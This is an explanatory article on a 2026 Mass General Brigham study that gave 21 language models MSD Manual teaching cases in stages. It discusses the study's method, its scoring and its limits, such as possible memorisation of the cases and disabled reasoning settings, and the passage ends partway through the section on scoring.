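# How the 2026 Mass General Brigham study tested AI diagnosis step by step

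## What the study set out to measure and where its method came from

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in text. Companies now market them for medical use, in some cases directly to patients, and researchers have tried several ways of testing how well they handle medical problems. In April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which describes a test that follows the course of a medical visit. They gave each of 21 models the facts of 29 published teaching cases in stages, asked questions along the way, and compared the answers with the published answer key.

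The study's two best-known claims appear in Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. It says that the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the facts, but that every model failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms that the doctor has not yet ruled out. The second figure counts an answer as a failure unless every part of it is right. A review on the health website Peter Attia MD pointed out that the same models scored around 75% when partly right answers received credit.

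The lead author, Arya Rao, is an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School. The senior author, Marc Succi, is a physician and the executive director of Mass General Brigham's MESH (Medically Engineered Solutions in Healthcare) Incubator. They and 15 co-authors published the paper in JAMA Network Open on 13 April 2026. A grant from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US government research funder, partly supported Rao. According to Mass General Brigham, the funder had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

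The study is cross-sectional, so it provides a snapshot of the models instead of following them over time. Rao and colleagues ran their analyses between January and December 2025, so the results describe models available by the end of that year. No patients took part, and no doctors answered the questions for comparison. The researchers state that they did not design the study to show whether the models are better or worse than clinicians.

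### From symptoms to treatment

The study's questions follow the stages of an ordinary diagnosis. Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, in the MSD Manual, describes those stages using the example of a patient with chest pain. The study also took its cases from the manual, a medical reference work known as the Merck Manual in the United States and Canada.

The complaint and basic facts such as the patient's age and sex already suggest several explanations. The patient may have a blocked blood supply to the heart, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung, or a blood clot in the lung. These possibilities form the first differential diagnosis, and ideally the doctor estimates a rough probability for each. The doctor then takes a detailed history and examines the patient. If the patient mentions recent leg pain and the doctor finds a swollen, tender leg, a clot in the lung becomes more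 likely, because such clots often start in the leg.

If doubt remains, the doctor orders tests. In Mandell's example, the heart tracing and chest X-ray are normal, which lowers the probability of the other three explanations and raises that of a clot. The doctor would probably then order a CT scan of the blood vessels in the chest. By the end, the probability of a clot is 98%, and the doctor can give that as the final diagnosis.

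Doctors do not always need that much certainty to start treatment. Mandell gives a formula for the probability at which a doctor should start treating: p = R/(B + R), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and R is the harm of treating someone who does not. In Mandell's hypothetical example, a clot-dissolving drug lowers deaths among heart attack patients by 3 percentage points and kills 1% of the people who receive it without having had a heart attack. The threshold is then 1/(3 + 1), or 25%, so a doctor should give the drug at a 25% chance of a heart attack, even though the patient probably has something else. This is one reason a good differential diagnosis has to include more than the most likely condition.

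Real cases are less orderly than this. In the National Academies' *The Diagnostic Process* (2015), an expert committee describes a cycle in which doctors gather information, interpret it, revise a working diagnosis and then gather more. The information can arrive in different orders, and a patient's response to treatment can itself change the diagnosis. Descriptions also differ on when the doctor first lists possible diagnoses. In Mandell's account, the doctor starts the list from the complaint alone. Cleveland Clinic's *Differential Diagnosis*, a guide for patients, places it after the physical examination, as do the MSD Manual's teaching cases.

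Rao and colleagues sorted the questions in those cases into five types, which they call domains. Four correspond to stages of the visit: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis and management (treatment and further care). The fifth covers miscellaneous clinical reasoning questions.

### Why the authors wanted a different benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Many of the most-cited medical benchmarks for LLMs consist of questions from licensing exams, above all the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Formats & Questions* shows the most common format: a description of a patient, a question, and a list of options with a single best answer. In one sample question, a 32-year-old woman has diabetes, failing kidneys and a low red blood cell count, and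 the candidate must pick the cause of the low count from ten options. The answer is a shortage of erythropoietin, the kidney hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The candidate has all the necessary facts from the start and knows that only one option earns the mark.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers like such questions because they are easy to obtain, standardized and simple to score. But they argue that the formats "fundamentally misrepresent the demands of clinical reasoning". A doctor has to combine information that keeps changing, cope with uncertainty, and make a series of decisions. On this view, a hospital can learn little from a high exam score about how a model would behave in a clinic.

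In one of the exam studies they cite, for example, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 350 sample questions and opened a new chat session for each entry so that nothing carried over. On the standard multiple-choice version, ChatGPT got between 56% and 61% right on the three exams, excluding answers that the graders could not classify. The pass mark is about 60%. Newer models routinely score above 90% on such exams, according to the review at Peter Attia MD. Researchers have a further reason to look for other tests, because they can no longer tell models apart with one that nearly every model passes easily.

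The objection applies more to the questions that LLM researchers have borrowed than to the licensing exam as a whole. Some USMLE questions come in sets of two or three that reveal new facts along the way, and candidates cannot go back to change an earlier answer. USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions* describes simulated cases in the exam's final part, where candidates type their own orders for tests and treatments, move a clock forward and wait for results while the patient may get better or worse. These cases are arguably closer to medical practice than the MSD Manual's, in which the test-taker chooses from a list of options.

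Rao and colleagues also object to newer benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench. They say the developers of these benchmarks use LLMs to generate both the test cases and the rubrics, the lists of points on which graders judge an answer. They see this as a threat to realism and to the validity of the scores. If a model generates both the cases and the rubrics, a high score may only show that the tested model's writing and reasoning resemble those of the model that generated the test.

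That description is only partly right for HealthBench. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians, and that physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. Some of the 5,000 conversations were synthetically generated, but others came from human testers trying to expose weaknesses. A model then checks each answer against the physicians' criteria. The description is therefore right about some of the cases, and it could also have covered the grading, but it is wrong about who wrote the rubrics. The Mass General Brigham study used cases by human experts and had medical students score the answers.

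### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The stepwise method dates from 2023, when a team of nine tried it on a single chatbot. The team included Rao, Succi and Adam Landman, who all went on to co-author the 2026 paper. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on all 36 teaching cases that the MSD Manual then offered online. They used the version dated 9 January 2023, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model.

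Each case starts with the patient's account of the illness, a review of other symptoms and the findings of a physical examination, then gives laboratory results. The questions are "select all that apply", so several options may be correct. The researchers pasted each case into ChatGPT piece by piece, with the questions as successive prompts. They used a new session for each case so that the answers to one would not influence the next. Within a case, ChatGPT could use everything earlier in the conversation, including its own answers. Because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt, three people each ran the cases separately. The team left out questions about images, which ChatGPT could not read at the time.

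Rao and colleagues scored every option as a separate decision. If a question listed several diagnostic tests and asked which were appropriate, ChatGPT earned a point for each test where its answer matched the MSD Manual's. The score for the question was the number of points divided by the number of decisions, averaged over the three runs. On a question with ten options, an answer that left out one needed test and included one pointless test would still score 80%. Two people independently scored all the answers by entering them into the MSD Manual's web pages, and their scores never differed.

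This rule is generous, which affects how to read the results. Someone who accepted or rejected each option by tossing a coin would earn half the points on average.

ChatGPT scored 71.7% overall, doing best on final diagnosis (76.9%) and worst on differential diagnosis (60.3%). Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *ChatGPT Shows ‘Impressive’ Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, put ChatGPT's score on management questions at 68%. Scores by case ranged from 83.8% for a man with testicular cancer to 55.9% for a woman whose headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. The researchers found no significant link between accuracy and the patient's age or gender, or the urgency of the condition. Accuracy did vary with question type, but all these factors together explained only 8.3% of the variation in scores.

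Rao and colleagues took the gap of 16.6 percentage points between differential and final diagnosis as a sign that ChatGPT improves as it receives more information about the patient. That is plausible, since the differential questions come before the test results and the final diagnosis questions come after them. But the gap could also reflect the form of the questions, because selecting the conditions a doctor cannot yet exclude is a different task from identifying the one the patient has.

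ChatGPT sometimes recommended unnecessary tests or treatments, and on several diagnosis questions it gave no diagnosis even though all the necessary information was available. On the few questions that asked for a number, such as a drug dose, it got the dose wrong more often than the drug.

The cases may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, since 34 of the 36 were online before that data ended in September 2021. The 2023 authors called this immaterial. They wanted to evaluate the tool as people would use it, and they considered agreement with the MSD Manual's answers desirable however it came about, because those answers represent the standard of care. This is reasonable for testing whether ChatGPT gives standard advice on textbook cases, but less so for testing whether it can reason through an unfamiliar case. In its 2026 paper, the group lists possible prior exposure as a limitation.

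### How the conclusion changed

Rao and colleagues concluded the 2023 paper by praising ChatGPT's "impressive accuracy in clinical decision-making". In the Mass General Brigham press release, Succi estimated that ChatGPT performed at about the level of a new medical school graduate. He also said no real benchmarks existed for such a comparison, and the team had not given the cases to any graduates.

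In 2026 the authors reached a much harsher conclusion, that current LLMs "cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making". Succi said in the new Mass General Brigham release that off-the-shelf models were not ready for clinical use without supervision. Yet average accuracy across all questions had risen to between 81% and 90%, depending on the model, from ChatGPT's 71.7% on a slightly larger set of cases from the same source.

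This is partly because the authors were answering a different question. In 2023 they wanted to know whether a general-purpose chatbot could work through a whole case at all. By 2026 several companies were promoting LLMs for patients to use, and Rao and colleagues directed their warning at those companies' claims. Succi said in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the key issue was whether a model "reasons reliably with uncertain data", not whether it sometimes gets the answer right.

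The concern about differential diagnosis dated back to at least 2023, when Succi called it "the meat and potatoes of medicine" and it was ChatGPT's weakest area. It was still the weakest area for the models of 2026, but the group had changed how it reported the results. The 2023 accuracy figures all include partial credit, so they cannot be compared with the 80% failure rate to determine whether models have become better or worse at this task.

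## The 29 cases and the questions they contain

Rao and colleagues took all 29 cases from the January 2025 update of the MSD Manual's professional version, which offers interactive case studies alongside its reference articles. Independent experts write the cases, and other experts review them before publication. Each case describes an invented patient, with questions for the reader at several points.

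The researchers used existing cases that came with questions and answers, so they could not, even by accident, write questions that suited some models better than others. But experts had written those questions for teaching, and they had no particular reason to make the questions on diagnosis as hard as the questions on treatment. When a model scores lower on one type of question, it may be worse at that part of medicine, or the questions may be harder.

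### What the cases are like

The cases use the headings of a doctor's notes. The history of present illness is the patient's account of the problem, and the review of systems covers other symptoms, organized by part of the body. The physical examination comes next, but the laboratory results appear only after the first questions.

In their 2023 paper, Rao and colleagues called these canonical cases of a kind that doctors commonly see, and many fit that description. A web page titled *默沙東MSD01-36* reproduces the opening histories of 36 MSD Manual cases. These are apparently the 36 the team used in 2023, because the two cases the paper identifies by number appear in the same positions on the page. The patients include a 62-year-old man with chest pain during exertion, a two-year-old boy with a cough and difficulty breathing, a 65-year-old man who has taken an overdose, and a woman who is 36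 weeks pregnant and has painless bleeding. Another woman has come for a scheduled diabetes check, so her case is probably more about treatment than diagnosis.

However, the set does not reflect the usual mix of patients doctors see. Four of the 36 patients have pain or a lump in the scrotum or testicle, compared with three whose main complaint is chest pain. Only three are children. The 2026 paper reports separate results for children, and if its 29 cases all come from this set, those results come from three patients at most.

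Rao and colleagues do not explain why the number of cases fell from 36 to 29. The manual may have withdrawn some cases, or the researchers may have left some out, which could have made the test easier or harder. Either way, the overall scores from 2023 and 2026 come from different sets of questions, which is another reason not to compare them too closely.

### The five types of question

The 2023 paper defines the question types most clearly. A differential diagnosis question asks which of several conditions the doctor cannot yet rule out. Rao and colleagues say the answer at that point has to rely on the history, the review of systems and the physical examination alone. A diagnostic testing question asks which steps would be appropriate to find out more, given the facts so far and the explanations still being considered. A final diagnosis question asks what the patient has, and the reader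 can now use the test results as well. A management question asks which treatments or other interventions are appropriate.

The remaining type, miscellaneous questions, covers medical knowledge that is relevant to the case but may not concern the patient. In 2026 the researchers called these "miscellaneous clinical reasoning questions", which makes them sound more demanding than they are. In 2023 the team had used them as the baseline for its statistical analysis because they test general knowledge and "not necessarily active clinical reasoning".

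On the manual's website, a differential question comes with a list of conditions. The reader has to judge each one but, unlike a doctor seeing a new patient, does not have to think of the possibilities.

### One case from start to finish

Merck Manuals' *Reccurent Headaches in a 31-yr-old Woman* (misspelled in the original) shows how the parts of a case fit together, though it may or may not be among the 29 cases from 2026. ChatGPT did worst on this case in 2023.

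The woman comes to the emergency department with severe pain at the back of her head that began suddenly about an hour ago. She calls it "the worst headache of my life". A sudden, extreme headache can mean bleeding around the brain, but she has had similar headaches for two years. They last about an hour, come with palpitations, light-headedness and unexplained anxiety, and usually follow exertion or straining on the toilet.

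The review of systems in the Merck Manuals case adds that the patient's right arm once became weak after a headache and recovered within an hour. Her neck sometimes swells during the attacks, and she has occasional pain in her left side. The page on her past medical history lists slightly raised blood pressure three months ago, a sister who died of a kidney problem at the age of three, two brothers with epilepsy, and a week's holiday in Spain. The reader has to decide which of these details matter.

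On examination she is anxious, with a pulse of 104 and a blood pressure of 150/90. The doctor finds nothing wrong with her nervous system but can't test her walking because she is in too much discomfort. Her neck moves freely, and two standard checks for irritation of the membranes around the brain are negative. Pressing on her upper abdomen makes the palpitations worse, a finding that is easy to miss in the Merck Manuals case.

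The next question in Merck Manuals, the differential question, is which of the listed diagnoses the history and examination cannot exclude. More than one answer is allowed. Bleeding around the brain should stay on the list, since a patient with a small bleed can have a normal examination. A tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones would explain the attacks. Migraine, if it were an option, would be harder to judge. It is common and can cause severe headaches with nausea, but it usually lasts longer than an hour and does not normally start so abruptly. A doctor might just say that migraine is unlikely, but the answer key would have to classify it as excluded or not excluded. The question does not specify how unlikely a condition must be before the reader should rule it out.

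After a stage on immediate steps, the woman has a CT scan of her head, and the reader of the Merck Manuals case has to choose the correct interpretation of the images. When she returns, her blood pressure has risen to 170/90 and her pulse to 110. The reader then has to select the best next steps for diagnosis and treatment, and again several answers may be correct.

The text that introduces this question in the Merck Manuals case does not include what the scan showed, which a person would have just seen in the images. A text-only model would lack that finding unless the researchers supplied it. When the team left out the image questions in 2023, it may also have removed a fact that ChatGPT needed for the questions after the scan.

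Test results come next, followed by the final diagnosis question. Here Merck Manuals tells the reader to select only one option, although both papers describe the cases as "select all that apply". The reader therefore has to find just one condition to answer this question fully correctly, whereas the differential question requires the right decision about every condition on the list.

Treatment orders and three more questions follow. One, in the Merck Manuals, asks which classes of drug could dangerously raise blood pressure in patients with pheochromocytoma, the hormone-producing tumour that the woman turns out to have. Another asks about the most likely complications of the disease. The wording of these questions reveals the correct diagnosis to anyone who chose the wrong one. A reader with enough medical knowledge could also answer them without seeing the case.

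The explanation at the end, Merck Manuals' *About the Case*, describes how the tumour releases hormones called catecholamines, including adrenaline, which cause high blood pressure either constantly or in attacks. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by measuring the products of these hormones in blood or urine, then use a CT or MRI scan to find the tumour and remove it if possible. The tumour typically grows in the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, which may be why pressing on the woman's abdomen made her palpitations worse.

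In 2023, Rao and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT might do better on more common diagnoses, because it scored low on this case and high on the case of the man with testicular cancer. Two cases are very weak evidence for that, and testicular cancer is itself fairly uncommon. The low score may also be due to the missing scan, or to several details in the case that could lead a reader to suspect a stroke or another brain disease.

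### How many questions there are

In 2026, Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses from 21 models, each of which went through every case three times. The number of questions follows from this:

16,254 ÷ (21 × 3) = 258

That is about nine questions per case. The headache case fits this average. Its Merck Manuals menu lists 15 stages, nine of which appear to be questions.

The calculation assumes that the total includes every question for every model. Three of the 21 models could not interpret images, and the researchers left the image questions out of those models' scores. If the total also excludes those questions, the test had slightly more than 258 questions. For example, 260 questions, including 14 that required images, would also produce 16,254 responses.

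Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who works on AI for the Spanish Society of Family and Community Medicine, considered the study's more than 16,000 responses one of its strengths. She wrote in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* that the number made the results more robust. This is partly true. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, and testing many models makes it less likely that a pattern is peculiar to one company's product. But all the responses concern the same 29 patients, so testing another 21 models would double the number of responses but would not show how models handle other patients.

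Differential diagnosis has even fewer questions. The headache case has one, and if that is typical, the study has about 29. Each model answered each question three times, which would give about 87 answers per model. A single question would then account for about 3.4% of a model's result in this domain, so a few questions with debatable answer keys could noticeably shift the results of all 21 models at once.

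### Textbook patients and fixed answers

Manso García also thought the cases came closer to medical practice than traditional multiple-choice tests. The headache case supports this, because the patient's condition changes between questions and the reader has to reconsider what to do. But Manso García pointed out that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient and much of the complexity of real life. Before the reader sees the headache case, someone has already asked the woman about her family, pressed on her abdomen and recorded the results in medical language. A patient typing into a chatbot at home would probably describe the headache and might not think to mention the palpitations.

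The cases also tend to show diseases in their usual form. Rao and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their patients had classic presentations and that unusual ones might reveal biases related to age or gender that their study had not found. Classic presentations should generally be easier to diagnose, so the high scores for final diagnosis may not apply to patients whose symptoms are unusual for their disease.

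Such cases appeal to the researchers mainly because every question has a settled answer, so anyone who scores a model against the same key should get the same result. This works best for the final diagnosis, because laboratory tests or scans can often show what the patient has. No test can show whether a doctor should have kept migraine on the list of possible diagnoses an hour earlier. For that question, the key records the judgment of the expert who wrote the case and the reviewers who approved it, and other competent doctors might disagree. Some of the differential diagnosis answers that the study counts as wrong could be disagreements of this kind, but nobody can tell how many without having doctors answer the same questions.

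### Whether the models had seen the cases before

Anyone can read the cases for free on the Merck Manuals website, and at least part of their text also appears on other websites, as *默沙東MSD01-36* shows. Nearly all the cases from the first study were online by September 2021, so if the 29 come largely from that set, almost any of the 21 models could have had them in its training data. The researchers turned off web search where they could to keep the models from looking up the answers, but they could not remove what a model had learned in training.

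In 2023 the group dismissed prior exposure to the cases as immaterial, but it now counts it as a limitation. The current position suits the 2026 study better because Rao and colleagues present its results as a measure of "baseline longitudinal clinical reasoning", and a model can reproduce a memorized answer without reasoning.

Exposure alone is a poor explanation for the low scores on differential diagnosis, because a model that had memorized the answer key would do well on those questions. If the models did benefit from having seen the cases, they would probably do even worse on differential questions about unfamiliar patients. The 2023 results suggest that exposure did not help ChatGPT much. The headache case was very probably online before ChatGPT's training data ended, but ChatGPT scored only 55.9% on it, not far above the 50% expected from coin-tossing under that study's scoring rule.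 Newer models may have retained more of their training data.

Exposure to the cases in training data could, however, have widened the gap between differential and final diagnosis. The name of the woman's disease appears in ordinary text on several pages of the headache case, including the closing explanation. The answer key to the differential question is harder to find, and even the 2023 scorers checked answers through the manual's interactive pages. A model could therefore have learned that this patient has a pheochromocytoma without learning which other conditions belong in the manual's differential.

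Such a model would do well on the final diagnosis, but it might do worse on the differential if it recognized the patient, named the tumour and left out the alternatives. To a researcher, this would look just like the behaviour Rao and colleagues criticize in their discussion when they write that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

But a model could behave the same way without having seen any of these cases. Medical textbooks describe pheochromocytoma as a cause of sudden headaches with palpitations and high blood pressure, so a model trained on them might also jump to that diagnosis. The final diagnosis questions may also be easier for everyone, because they provide more information and, at least in the headache case, have only one correct option. So the gap between the scores is not evidence that the models had seen the cases.

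Researchers could investigate this by writing new cases in the same format or altering the existing ones. For example, they could keep the opening of the headache case but change the test results to point to a different disease. A model that relied on memory would tend to diagnose a pheochromocytoma anyway. Rao and colleagues used the cases exactly as the manual presents them, so they could not separate memory from reasoning in this way.

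## How each case was released to the models

Rao and colleagues kept the manual's wording and order. They sent a model the opening of a case, asked the first question, recorded the answer, sent the next facts and continued until no questions remained. A run is one model's complete pass through one case. Each of the 21 models went through each of the 29 cases three times, for a total of 1,827 runs.

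### One run, step by step

Merck Manuals' *Left-sided Abdominal Pain in a 45-yr-old Man* is a fairly simple example of the sequence, though like the headache case it may or may not be among the 29. The man comes to the emergency department after six hours of pain that began suddenly in his left flank and spreads towards his groin. The pain comes and goes, and eases when he walks around. His urine looks dark, but passing it does not hurt. This pattern is typical of a kidney stone, but a doctor would also consider other causes, such as diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

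The review of systems, past medical history and physical examination follow. The differential question comes after them and takes the same form as in the headache case.

The models answered in free text, which the scorers later matched to the manual's options. The models presumably saw these too, because Rao and colleagues say they presented the questions exactly as the manual does, and a question that begins "which of the following" would make little sense without the options.

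The second question in the Merck Manuals case asks for the most appropriate steps to guide diagnosis and treatment, and again several answers may be correct. After answering, the model receives test results. The man's urine contains 20 to 25 red blood cells per microscope field (a healthy person would have a few at most), but no bacteria and almost no white blood cells, so an infection is unlikely. The model then receives more results, followed by the final diagnosis question and a question about treatment. The case ends with four more questions.

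That makes eight questions, but the number and order vary. Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man* appears to have only six, and its menu has no separate step for a final diagnosis. "Management" does not always come last. In another of the manual's cases, *Syncope in an 80-yr-old Woman*, the reader has to choose urgent steps before seeing any test results. This is realistic, because doctors often have to stabilize a patient before they know what is wrong.

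The longest of these cases, *Loss of Consciousness in a 50-yr-old Man*, has about 12 questions. After two sets of test results, it has an "interim differential diagnosis" step, where the reader presumably has to reconsider the list of possible diagnoses. This step does not fit Rao and colleagues' 2023 definition of a differential question because it comes after test results. If the 2026 study included this case, the researchers had to decide which domain the question belonged to, but they do not discuss such questions in the main paper.

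### What the models knew at the differential stage

Mass General Brigham says in its press release that the procedure started with basics such as a patient's age, gender and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results, and that the medical students assessed the models at each stage. TechTarget gives a similar description. A reader could easily conclude from these accounts that the models had to produce a differential diagnosis from age, gender and symptoms alone, and that they failed because they had so little information.

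The release gives the order of the facts correctly, but in the manual, the first request for a differential comes after the physical examination. The menus of all five cases described so far, including the headache case, follow this order.

By that point in the headache case, for example, Merck Manuals has provided the woman's medical history, medications and physical exam findings. The main thing missing is test results.

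At the start of a case, the models had less information than at the final diagnosis, but they had what a doctor would normally have before ordering tests. They probably also had a list of conditions to choose from. The task was therefore less open-ended than Rao suggested in the Mass General Brigham release by saying that the models struggle at "the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information".

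A patient who consults a chatbot at home usually gives it much less information than this. That would also change the correct answer, because a doctor who has not examined the patient can rule out fewer conditions. Rao and colleagues did not test how well the models handle that situation.

### How earlier answers stayed in the conversation

The researchers reached 18 of the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send text to another and receive the reply. A model used this way has no access to previous requests, so the researchers' software had to resend the whole conversation each time. According to Rao and colleagues, each request contained a system message defining the clinical task, all the earlier prompts, and all the model's earlier answers. By the last question of the abdominal pain case, a model would therefore have received seven of its own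 answers along with the facts of the case.

A system message is a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation. Rao and colleagues do not quote theirs in the main paper, but its wording could have affected the results. For instance, a model told to be concise might name fewer conditions than one told to be thorough.

For GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro and GPT-o3-Mini, the researchers used web pages instead. They entered the parts of each case in order in a single session and relied on the website to keep track of the conversation. The effect should be similar, but a company's website can add its own instructions, and Rao and colleagues mention their system message only for the API models. They acknowledge the mixture of interfaces as a limitation. The study classes all three models as reasoning models, so any effect of the website would have influenced only that group's results.

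Carrying the conversation forward makes the test more like a medical visit, in which the doctor remembers his or her earlier thinking. It also means that a model's mistakes stay in the conversation it reads before each new answer. If a model wrongly ruled out a kidney stone at the first question about the man with abdominal pain, it would have to contradict that answer to reach the right diagnosis when the urine results arrived. It might do so without difficulty, or it might interpret the blood in the urine to fit what it had already written. Doctors face a similar problem, known as anchoring, when they hold on to a first impression despite new evidence.

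As a result, the answers within a run are not independent, and a single misunderstanding could lower a model's score on several questions. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but they could have done so by repeating the later questions in new sessions, with the model's earlier answers removed or replaced by correct ones. Any rise in the scores would show how much the earlier mistakes had mattered.

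However, these carried-over mistakes cannot explain the poor results on differential diagnosis. The differential question comes first in all five cases, before the model has given any answers that could mislead it. The exception is a second differential, like the one in the case of the unconscious man. The questions that earlier mistakes could affect are mostly the later ones, including the final diagnosis, where the models did best.

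As in 2023, nothing carried over from one case to another, or between runs of the same case.

### Whether the models saw the correct answers

Rao and colleagues do not report in the main paper whether the models saw the answer key's choices between steps. If the models did see them, each would have a correct list of possible diagnoses from the first question onward, even if its own answer had been wrong. The final diagnosis would then be much easier, and the model's earlier mistakes would matter less.

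The description of the API requests suggests that the models did not see the answer key. It lists the patient's presentation, the questions and the model's own responses, but no corrections. In 2023, Rao and colleagues checked the answers separately, on the manual's web pages, which also suggests this. The models could still have seen the answers if a prompt copied from the manual included feedback.

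### The facts arrive whatever the model answers

According to Mass General Brigham's press release, a model received the next set of information even if it had failed at the differential diagnosis. The same applied to every other stage. A model could reject the correct disease, choose useless tests and still receive all the results it needed for the final diagnosis.

The models had to say which tests were appropriate, and the researchers scored those answers, but the answers did not affect what information the models received next. In the abdominal pain case, a model that asked only for a CT scan would still receive the urine and blood results, because the manual shows those results to every reader. Succi's statement in TechTarget that the model "has to order its own lab test" and get information based on those tests is therefore only partly true.

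The models also could not ask the patient questions. The man in the Merck Manuals case reports no black stools and no change in his bowel habits, and the model receives this information without having to identify it as relevant.

The results can help even a model that has chosen its tests badly. In the abdominal pain case, the manual introduces them with the words "Results of appropriate testing return", so the reader learns that the tests shown were good choices. The wording of a result can also suggest a diagnosis. In *Syncope in an 80-yr-old Woman*, the chest X-ray shows a slightly enlarged heart outline, and the manual reports that the heart tracing shows no "electrical alternans", a beat-to-beat change in the height of the signal that can occur when a large amount of fluid collects around the heart. Although the sign is absent, its mention gives a reader who had not thought of fluid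 around the heart a reason to consider it.

A poor differential can have more serious consequences in a hospital than in the study. A doctor who never considers a hormone-producing tumour may not order the test that detects it, and the patient may go home with a diagnosis of migraine. In the study, the same oversight would lower a model's score on one or two questions, but the model would still receive the test result. The high scores for final diagnosis therefore show how well the models interpret suitable tests that someone else has chosen. They do not estimate how often a model would reach the right diagnosis if it had to manage the case itself. Some other researchers' evaluations do require this, revealing only the results that the model requests.

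A fixed order still lets the researchers compare answers directly, because every model answers the same questions with the same facts about the patient. It also lets them learn from the later stages of a case that started badly. If models received only the results of tests they chose, a poor choice could lead to a wrong final diagnosis even in a model that was very good at interpreting results, and it would be hard to tell the two skills apart.

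The fixed order also limits what the study can show about how models revise their opinions. In most of these cases the models give a differential only once, so there is little evidence of whether they can refine one, although Rao and colleagues contrast them with clinicians, who "iteratively refine differential diagnoses". The interim differential in the case of the unconscious man comes closer to testing this.

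### The 21 models

The models came from five companies, and newer generations have since replaced them. The table also shows which ones Rao and colleagues classed as reasoning models.

| Developer | Classed as reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
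| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 3 |

Rao and colleagues call all 21 of these frontier models, a term that usually means the most capable ones available, though some of them fit that description poorly. Anthropic and Google sold Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as fast, cheap alternatives to their larger models, and both were more than a year old by the end of 2025. The range helps show how models have changed, but an average across all 21 does not describe the best models of the time.

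All the models were general-purpose, with no special training or tools for medicine. This suits the researchers' aim of testing what a member of the public could use, but the study doesn't show how well a system built for hospitals would do.

### Default settings, no web search and three runs

The researchers left the models on their default settings. As in 2023, they ran each case three times because answers can vary. This time, software assembled the requests for the 18 API models, so differences between the people entering the cases could no longer affect those models' answers.

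Turning off web search and similar features kept the models from looking up the cases and put them on a more equal footing, since not all of them could search. It also took away tools that doctors routinely use, such as guidelines and calculators for checking whether a drug is safe for a patient. Rao and colleagues accept that access to such tools might improve the models' results, particularly in the later stages of a case. They describe the scores as a baseline, not the best the models could achieve.

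The scores for three models exclude the image questions. Rao and colleagues do not name these models in the main text, but two of them are presumably DeepSeek V3 and R1, which accept only text.

### Reasoning models with reasoning switched off

Some models can work through a problem in intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Rao and colleagues classed a model as a reasoning model if its developer had explicitly optimized it to do this, and 11 of the 21 models met the definition. However, they report that they did not enable the reasoning setting in models that had one, so the models classed as reasoning models did not necessarily reason step by step during the test.

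The rule changed nothing for GPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1, which always work through intermediate steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus answer directly unless the user turns on a feature called extended thinking. If the researchers followed their rule, both Claude models answered directly, like the models in the other group, even though the study counts them as reasoning models.

GPT-5 is harder to classify. It reasons by default in OpenAI's API, and developers who want less reasoning have to turn it down. Rao and colleagues say they used default settings and did not enable reasoning, but it is not clear how both could be true for GPT-5. They do not list in the main paper which models had a reasoning setting or how they set it.

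They say they did this to assess "the base models only". AI researchers often use "base model" for a model that has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot, but here it seems to mean the product without optional extras. They also wanted a controlled comparison between companies. Optional reasoning comes in different forms and amounts, so there is no obvious way to give every model the same amount. Leaving it off is simple and matches what many people do when they ask a chatbot a question.

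The rule could only affect models whose reasoning was optional, so the comparison is less equal than it looks. Anthropic's two reasoning models probably ran without reasoning, while GPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1 still used it. A difference in scores between these models could therefore come from the models or from the reasoning setting.

The rule also makes the two groups harder to compare. The reasoning models did better overall, but if some of them were not reasoning, the gap may understate how much reasoning helps. The reasoning models are also newer on average, however, so part of the gap may reflect other improvements. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking would have shown the effect of reasoning more clearly, because nothing else about the model would have changed.

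Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* lists among the study's limitations that search and reasoning were disabled. Mass General Brigham's press release mentions neither, so someone who read only the release would not know that some models might have done better with a different setting.

The reasoning setting probably does not explain the headline result, though. According to Mass General Brigham, that result applies to all 21 models, including GPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1, which always reason. Enabling reasoning in the Claude models might have raised their scores, but those two models' results suggest it would not have brought the failure rate close to zero.

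## How each answer was scored

Nine of the study's authors, all medical students, compared the models' answers with the MSD Manual's answer key. If they shared the work equally, each scored about 1,800 answers.

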